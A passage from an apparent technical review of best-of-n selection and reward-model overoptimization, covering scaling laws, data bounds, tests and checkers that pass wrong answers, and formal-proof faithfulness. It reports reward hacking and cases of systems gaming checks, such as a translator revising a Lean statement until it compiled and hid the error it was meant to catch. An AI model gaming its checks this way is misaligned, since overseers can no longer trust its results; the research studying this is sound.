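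Being right on average at every level of quality does not prevent the problem. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 get normal noise with standard deviation 2, and the scorer measures all others exactly. The very highest scores then go to lucky answers from the noisy group, so the average quality of accepted answers approaches 1 rather than growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

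Harder selection does more harm when the scorer's noise is largest for bad answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed and its spread varies with answer quality, best-of-n eventually settles on the quality level with the largest spread, even if that level is below average. In simulations where noise was largest for bad answers, true reward started to fall within 512 draws in four of six cases, and in the worst case it ended lower than under random selection. One of the failing scorers still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

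Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores are normal, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones. The best score in each group grows roughly like $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the means matter most at small n and the spreads at large n. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The wrong answers catch up at around

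$$n^\star = e^{g^2/2},$$

where g is the gap between the two means divided by the gap between the two standard deviations. This is a rough scale for the crossover rather than the best n, and it ignores how rare correct answers are. It is still useful for showing how sensitive the outcome is. Let correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers mean 0. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover is near n = 3,000. With 1.5 it is near n = 7. The scorer's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer barely changes, from 73% to 71%, so a test of pairwise accuracy would hardly distinguish the two scorers.

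### When optimization itself is the danger

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a more extreme kind of selection, in which an agent that knows its environment picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward from all possible policies. They compare the outcome with two baselines. One is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want, such as an untrained controller that leaves a robot lying on the floor. The other is expert pursuit of an arbitrary goal, which could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these baselines.

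They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

worth of information about the true reward. Here $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, v is roughly the value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal, and Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. The number p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over environments. For a threshold of 0.5, v = 0.01 and p of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A pairwise preference conveys at most one bit, so people would have to supply at least 2.3 million of them. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement for a capable coding agent would be far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

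That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. An extension groups similar outcomes but still assumes that values are independent between groups. Best-of-n is also a much weaker optimizer than this agent, because it can only choose among n samples from the reference model.

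As in the one-in-1,000 example, results in the model can improve and then worsen as optimization increases. Random behavior is safe, unlimited optimization is catastrophic, and something in between can beat both. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some limited strength of optimization do better than the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the baseline policies are better than others. Their result does not guarantee that limited optimization will help with the particular proxy a developer has.

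### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that the rise and fall is a general law. Their theorem concerns selection rules with a single strength setting, such as n, where raising the setting consistently shifts probability toward answers with higher proxy reward. Best-of-n qualifies, since going from n to a larger m multiplies the weight at percentile u by $(m/n)u^{m-n}$, which increases with u. For any such rule and any bounded true reward, the theorem has expected true reward either moving in one direction as selection strengthens or turning exactly once. This gives four regimes, which depend on how true quality changes with the proxy score at the bottom and top of the scale:

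| Regime | Quality as score rises, at the bottom | Quality as score rises, at the top | True reward as selection strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Yano and colleagues find the same four patterns when answers are either right or wrong. In that setting, drawing a second answer helps if the scorer prefers a correct answer to a wrong one more than half the time, and the upper tails of the scores determine what happens at very large n.

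The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of answers are wrong, the next 49% are right, the next 0.99% are wrong, and the top 0.01% are right. Best-of-n accuracy then rises from 49% at n = 1 to 93% at n = 6, falls to about 5.5% at n = 500, and rises again to 63% at n = 10,000. If quality also rose very slightly at both ends of the scale, this would count as monotonic improvement in the table. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

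Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a version that avoids the problem. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at score percentile u. Since best-of-n gives percentile u the weight $n u^{n-1}$, its expected true reward is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

They show that $V_n$ has no more turning points than Q and may have fewer. True reward is therefore guaranteed to turn at most once only if Q does. The one-in-1,000 example meets this condition because Q rises up to the 99.9th percentile and then drops to −3. Normally distributed scores for right and wrong answers also meet it. Even when Q rises and then falls, selection may bring no initial gain. If Q(u) = u(1 − u), two draws do exactly as well as one, and every further draw makes the result worse.

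Quality declines at large n only if it falls somewhere near the top of the score range, which depends on the scorer, model and task. Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "an inevitable property of a broad class of inference-time mechanisms." That is too strong even where the theorem holds, since steady improvement is one of its four regimes. Gui, Shao and colleagues checked 65 pairings of a task with a trained reward model, using 32 answers per prompt. Only one showed a clear rise followed by a fall, and three others got worse from the start. Larger n might have revealed more declines.

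Even if true reward has a single peak for each prompt as n increases, the average over all prompts can have several peaks when easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late. An operator who raises n until the average first dips could then stop well below the best n.

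## Measured gains and losses when selecting with reward models

Whether harder selection backfires depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed, which researchers can only learn by measuring them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, optimized against those models, and asked paid labelers whether the results were better than the summaries the posters had written.

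The best-known decline in that work came from reinforcement learning. Light optimization against an early version of the reward model improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. By then, one of the optimized models was 250 nats from its starting point, compared with at most 6.6 nats for best-of-2,048, the largest n in the same work.

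Within that smaller range, the researchers ran best-of-n with three reward models and with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and it seemed to degrade much faster.

Mapping such curves with human raters is expensive because each curve has many settings, and reliably distinguishing a 60% preference rate from a 62% one takes about 9,000 comparisons at each setting.

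### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it on human preferences. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers labeled whichever answer had the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used best-of-n to select the answer with the highest proxy score and treated its gold score as its true reward. The gold scores average 0 for the reference model and have a standard deviation of 1.

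A statistical shortcut makes large n affordable. Suppose the experimenter has N answers to a prompt, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random subset of n of them, the answer at position k wins with probability

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N, using a single pool of answers.

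Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that a curve with two coefficients fits it well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) = \alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The benefit of selection grows with the square root of the distance and the harm grows with the distance itself, so the harm eventually exceeds the benefit. The researchers chose this form when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the form than a good fit to data they already had.

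"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes α and β to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the proxy makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score. The paper suggests that β mostly reflects correlations that fail outside the proxy's training data.

### Where the peak falls

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

$$d^\star = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^\star = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R(d^\star) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

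(A chart caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) To convert the peak into a number of draws, set the formula log n − (n−1)/n equal to KL*. For large n this gives roughly

$$n^\star \approx e^{\,1+\alpha^2/4\beta^2}.$$

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values. The peak is then at 4 nats, or about 148 draws.

| n | KL, in nats | Gain in gold score |
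|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The peak is very flat when measured in draws. Any n from 17 to about 2,700 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain, and selection would do no better than a random answer only at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. If the curve holds, an operator who misses the peak by a factor of five loses little on average.

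The location of the peak is much harder to estimate than its height, because n* depends exponentially on the square of α/β. Reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 148 draws to about 1,400, so an operator who estimated β with a 20% error could be wrong about the best n by a factor of ten. Because the curve is flat near its peak, this mistake does less harm than its size suggests.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

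Larger proxies were more robust. Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. They left out proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these were barely better than chance.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeated passes over the same data made little difference. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues warn that the 2,000-comparison threshold contradicts some other results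 inside OpenAI and might be specific to their setup.

The 6-billion-parameter model wrote better answers before selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This suggests that stronger models don't exploit a scorer sooner, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two model sizes.

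For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve had log d in place of the second d. Both the rise and the fall required far more KL than with best-of-n, because each training step changes the model that the previous step produced and the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with human labelers. At equal average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved the model farther. The proxy score is an imperfect scale for comparing how hard two methods have optimized, but it is better than KL. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold score than best-of-n for the same rise in proxy score, but its gold score later peaked higher.

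### How much selection the preference data can support

More comparisons should let a developer apply more optimization pressure, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model.

In their model, there is a large universe of possible answers, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these answers suitable. The developer has M pairwise comparisons, collected without knowing which prompt will come. The reference model picks a suitable answer blindly, and the selecting system may use the comparisons but may move at most K nats from the reference model on average. Its expected gain in true reward, Δ, then satisfies

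$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof gives two separate limits, and the smaller one binds. The first comes from the distance. A standard inequality relating averages to KL divergence gives, for every positive t,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh proved this bound for the proxy score, and here it applies to true reward.

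The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the system can't do better than the best of them. Let Z be that answer's advantage over the average, or zero if no compared answer is both suitable and above average. Adding up the contributions of all the candidates shows that the expected value of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which leads to

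$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This has the same form as the first inequality, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same minimization finishes the proof. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer trains the reward model, so better training can't avoid the limit.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the maximum gain only a little. If one answer in 1,000 suits a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 3 million allow at most 4.2.

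Aouad and colleagues also show that the limit can nearly be reached. Their construction takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. It then picks the highest-ranked suitable answer that the KL budget allows. For large K and M, this gives a bound of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of log(1 + 2pM), so the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the result if there are enough comparisons to average them out.

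Their practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Best-of-n moves the model by about log n − 1 nats, so this advice means increasing n roughly in proportion to M. The construction stops improving earlier, at an n that grows only with the square root of M. Together, the bounds suggest that ten times as much data justifies somewhere between 3 and 10 times as many draws. Nobody knows p for a real mix of prompts, however, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. The bound also levels off at large K instead of turning downward, so it shows where more selection stops helping but not where it starts to hurt.

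### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a much larger version of the gold-model design. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers paired these answers to make training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They repeated the test with exponential tilting instead of best-of-n, and with noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons.

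They then fitted the peak gain with four functions of M, each with two free coefficients. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for some of the settings:

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
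| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but are much less decisive between √(log M) and log M. For the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not separate the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With exact labels and the two larger proxies, the tests favored √(log M). The two laws are hard to distinguish because each is almost a linear function of the other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and they diverge only beyond that range. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement seen across the whole experiment under √(log M), and 74% under log M. Either way, a developer who buys more labels would get steeply diminishing returns.

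The fit is a little surprising, because real gold scores don't follow the model's normal distribution. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side. The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the advice about the KL budget only indirectly.

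### What a gold model can't show about people

One question in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole (0.55). The gold score was therefore highest with the most samples, although almost anyone would choose "A sponge" as the best answer.

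Mistakes like this don't show up in the averages because the gold model defines what counts as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since their experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people actually want. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels can also inherit its biases, and selection that exploits a shared bias is then measured as a gain. Length is a likely example. When human editors improved a summary by making it shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored the improved version higher about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. If a gold model had the same weakness, a proxy that picked overlong answers would seem to be doing well. Gold-model experiments therefore probably understate the loss of quality that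 people would see.

A different gold model might also give a different curve. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of 7,350 words and phrases, such as names of things, with human rankings. The models differed considerably from people and from one another. The rank correlation with people was 0.19 among highly ranked items and 0.08 among low-ranked ones. The items were short and the human voters saw pictures, so the result is weak evidence about full answers, but it is still a reason to repeat a gold-model experiment with a second gold model.

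Real labels are also less consistent than those from Gao and colleagues' gold model, which never contradicted each other. Researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues' noisy labels come close to that agreement rate, but their errors are random, whereas human disagreement often has causes that more data won't average out.

### Measurements against people and other standards

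Some experiments measure quality without a gold model. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) tested reward models on programming problems with checkable solutions and found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did significantly worse as the number of samples grew. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) selected among drafts written for a particular user and measured how closely the selected draft matched what that user had written. On news writing, scores stayed flat from n = 1 to n = 64 with four general-purpose reward models. With one of them, word overlap, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.038 on scholarly writing and 0.025 on tweets, and the largest gain with any of the four on these two tasks was 0.009. Selecting with a scorer trained for personalization improved results on all nine datasets, so the candidates did include better drafts. The ROUGE results showed that word overlap is a poor measure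 of quality, but it is more suitable here because the goal was to resemble a specific text.

Human ratings of best-of-n are less common. In machine translation, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) reported that raters judged translations chosen by a learned quality metric to be worse than those from beam search, a standard method that looks for a highly probable translation. The metric had scored its own choices higher, though some of its choices had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. The metric was only partly responsible for the poor results, because the candidates were random samples and many of them were bad.

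In a more recent test on music, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, generated ten 10-second clips for each of 2,183 text prompts with two small music models and used a reward model to pick the best of 1, 3 or 10. Automatic quality measures rose steadily with n for both models. Listeners who compared the clips in pairs did not always prefer those selected with a larger n, and for one model they saw little difference between best-of-3 and best-of-10. They preferred real recordings to all the selected clips. The test shows gains in listener preference leveling off early, but because n stopped at 10, it can't show whether those gains would later reverse.

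An average over raters can also hide which raters benefit from selection. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected several human ratings per answer on a set of chatbot questions and compared ways of choosing from the same candidates. Answers chosen by ordinary best-of-n averaged 7.56, while those chosen by a rule that also avoided answers likely to divide raters averaged 8.08. The rule's advantage was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters agreed most and 1.04 points on the fifth where they agreed least.

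## Selecting with tests and checkers that pass some wrong answers

Unit tests and proof checkers give only two grades, pass and fail. A system that selects with them can keep sampling until an answer passes and return that one. Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each draw, every correct answer passes, and a wrong answer passes with probability f, the *false positive rate*. A draw is a correct pass with probability p and a wrong pass with probability (1 − p)f, so the share of passing answers that are correct is

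$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

When a test passes every correct answer and a fraction f = 0.05 of wrong ones, 69% of the answers that pass are correct if a fraction p = 0.10 of all sampled answers are correct. At p = 0.01, only 17% of the answers that pass are correct, because there are 99 wrong answers for every correct one and about five of them pass.

Resampling can't raise these figures, because the first answer to pass is simply a random draw from the answers that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that the system returns a correct answer within n draws. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the probability that a draw passes, it is

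$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

The fraction p/s is the ceiling, and the rest is the probability that anything passes at all. With f = 0.05:

| n | p = 0.10: some draw is correct | p = 0.10: system returns a correct answer | p = 0.01: some draw is correct | p = 0.01: system returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 63% | 17% |
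| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 69% | nearly 100% | 17% |

On a single problem, extra draws do not cause overoptimization. True reward levels off instead of falling, because all passing answers have the same proxy reward and the system does not favor the worse ones. Raising that level requires a better reference model, a lower f, or another scorer to rank the passing answers. The KL divergence also levels off, at log(1/s), which is 2.8 nats for p = 0.01. Harder problems need much stricter tests. For 95% of passing answers to be correct, f can be at most about one in 170 when p = 0.10 and one in 1,900 when p = 0.01.

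### Late passes come from hard problems

Real workloads mix easy and hard problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. With ten tries per problem, it solves 61% of them, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% in ten tries.

Such a mix can make accuracy fall as the number of attempts grows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, illustrate this with a model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on short Python tasks. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The language model writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system returns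 the first program that passes, these numbers imply the following:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct program returned | Tasks with a wrong program returned | Accuracy of returned programs | Correct minus wrong, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 79% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 76% | 46.1 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 73% | 44.5 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 72% | 43.2 |

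The first attempt produces a passing program for 90% of the easy tasks but only 35% of the hard ones. After two failed attempts, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and on hard tasks 63% of passing programs are wrong. The tests are as good on the third attempt as on the first, but by then the system mostly applies them to tasks the model usually fails.

More attempts still solve more tasks, so the best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. The best limit is two if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one if it does twice as much. Above about five times as much, the system should not attempt the tasks.

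### Programs that pass the tests and are wrong

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks, as the verifier. They counted a passing program as correct only if it also passed the many additional tests in HumanEval+ or MBPP+. For most models they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

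One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded each number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and this error rate fell roughly linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. For some models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single untested attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Unlimited resampling with those tests could not bring these models up to GPT-4o's level. Resampling with better tests could, so the limit depends on both the model and the tests.

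To find the best number of attempts, the researchers gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and did not penalize computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the test. With lower penalties, the best number varied more. It was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models because their share of wrong programs grew slowly with more attempts. The researchers found no intuitive reason for this difference.

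Weaker models have a lower p, which by the formula is enough to raise the share of their passing programs that are wrong. But their wrong programs are less likely to pass. Iyengar reanalyzed the HumanEval samples and found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls with ability. Both findings can be true. If a weak model is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with f = 31%, then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so simple tests miss more of them. An operator who switches models therefore has to measure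 f again.

### Lowering the false positive rate

Adding tests lowers f most when the new tests catch mistakes that the old ones miss. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an automated search for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. In programming contests, candidates that pass every official test can still differ on such an input, and if only one output is correct, at least one of those candidates is wrong.

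Adding independent checks would quickly reduce f, the share of wrong answers that pass. If each check passes 5% of wrong answers, two independent checks pass 0.25% and three pass 0.0125%. If 1% of sampled answers are correct (p = 0.01), accuracy among passing answers would rise from 17% with one check to 80% with two and 99% with three. If every check passes the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 17% however many checks there are.

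Adding more tests written by a language model can do little to improve selection if the tests share the same mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied selection among 64 candidate programs when the model that wrote the tests was working from a false premise about the task. The extra tests relied on the same premise, and increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate of false-premise failures unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only 2.6 points on MBPP.

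Real verifiers also reject some correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard scoring script for school mathematics that looks for the phrase "The answer is" and marks many correct answers wrong if they use other words. Stroebl and colleagues consider such rejections less of a problem, since the system can usually keep sampling until a correct answer passes. That holds if f is zero. Otherwise, a wrong answer may pass while the system keeps sampling, and p in the formula must be multiplied by the share of correct answers that pass. With p = 0.10 and f = 0.05, tests that reject half of the correct answers lower the ceiling from 69% to 53%.

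Rejecting an answer does the most damage when there is no second attempt. In Iyengar's data on agents that fix software bugs, accepting a single patch only if a language model rated it at least 50% likely to be correct lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Wrong rejections may also be easier for developers to find. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a test suite for coding agents. Of these, 24 made the tests reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Developers are more likely to investigate an unexpected failure than an unexpected pass, so the count probably understates the defects that let incorrect work pass.

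### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, the usual automatic check compares the final answer with a reference answer. Even when this comparison is exact, it can pass a solution whose reasoning is wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for the integer part of $\sqrt[3]{4}+\sqrt[3]{2}+1$. The model computed the sum as 3.31758 and answered 3. The sum is actually about 3.847, so the answer is right despite the mistake. In another case, Llama-3.1-70B listed the steps for solving a contest problem, did none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245. The problem may have been in its training data.

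Wang and colleagues had people review solutions line by line to find out how often those with correct answers had flawed reasoning. Llama models and math-specialized Qwen models wrote the solutions to 90 problems from AIME, an American high-school contest, 100 from MATH and 100 from an Olympiad-level set. The systems chose solutions with best-of-n, a vote weighted by a reward model, or tree search, in some tests from as many as 256 candidates. Reviewers marked a solution with a correct answer as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, used invalid logic, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. They could ignore slips that did not affect the answer.

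As n grew, accuracy generally rose under both the automatic check and human review, but the gap between them persisted. Faulty solutions that passed the automatic check were more common on harder problems and from general-purpose models. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model had a lower false positive rate than Llama-3.1-70B.

The gap was widest for coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the n final answers is correct. Under the automatic check, coverage was far above best-of-n accuracy, but human review shrank that difference considerably because many of the extra correct answers came from faulty solutions. Better scorers could therefore improve best-of-n accuracy by less than the automatic coverage figures imply.

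Whether these cases count as errors depends on what the user wants. They don't matter to someone who needs only the number, but a student who wants to learn the method gets a bad explanation. The models in the test date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length, so the gap may be larger or smaller now.

### Formal proofs and what they state

Proof assistants such as Lean come close to f = 0. A person or model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. If f is exactly zero, the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. More search can then only help, and a failed attempt wastes only computation.

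In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he released the proof only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has 17 million lines, too many to check by reading. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The communities certified it as correct before anyone had explained its ideas.

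Even proof checkers occasionally accept invalid proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel. An independent checker called nanoda had a different bug, and a week-old version also accepted the false proof.

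Even rare bugs matter when correct proofs are also rare. If one in a million of a model's attempts is a correct proof and another one in a million is a false proof that passes, half of the accepted proofs are false. Lean's developers fixed the bug quickly and later added four more kernels, which de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes. One, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method is consistent, provided set theory is. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. The Riemann proof passed both.

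A larger gap remains between the formal statement and its intended meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A faithful translation says that at some point the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement says only that for every point there is some point with a value at least as high. This is true because each point can be compared with itself, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof.

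Search tends to find such loopholes because weakened statements are easier to prove. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) describe how the AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 in a weaker form than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof. They also ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with machine-checkable evidence of a defect. Some versions overlap, so these are not counts of distinct problems. Defects can also make problems impossible to prove. Two provers solved none of 20 such problems, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two.

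The translation step can also add selection pressure. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student's small error kept the Lean statement from compiling, and the system revised the statement until it compiled, which corrected the error the system was supposed to check.

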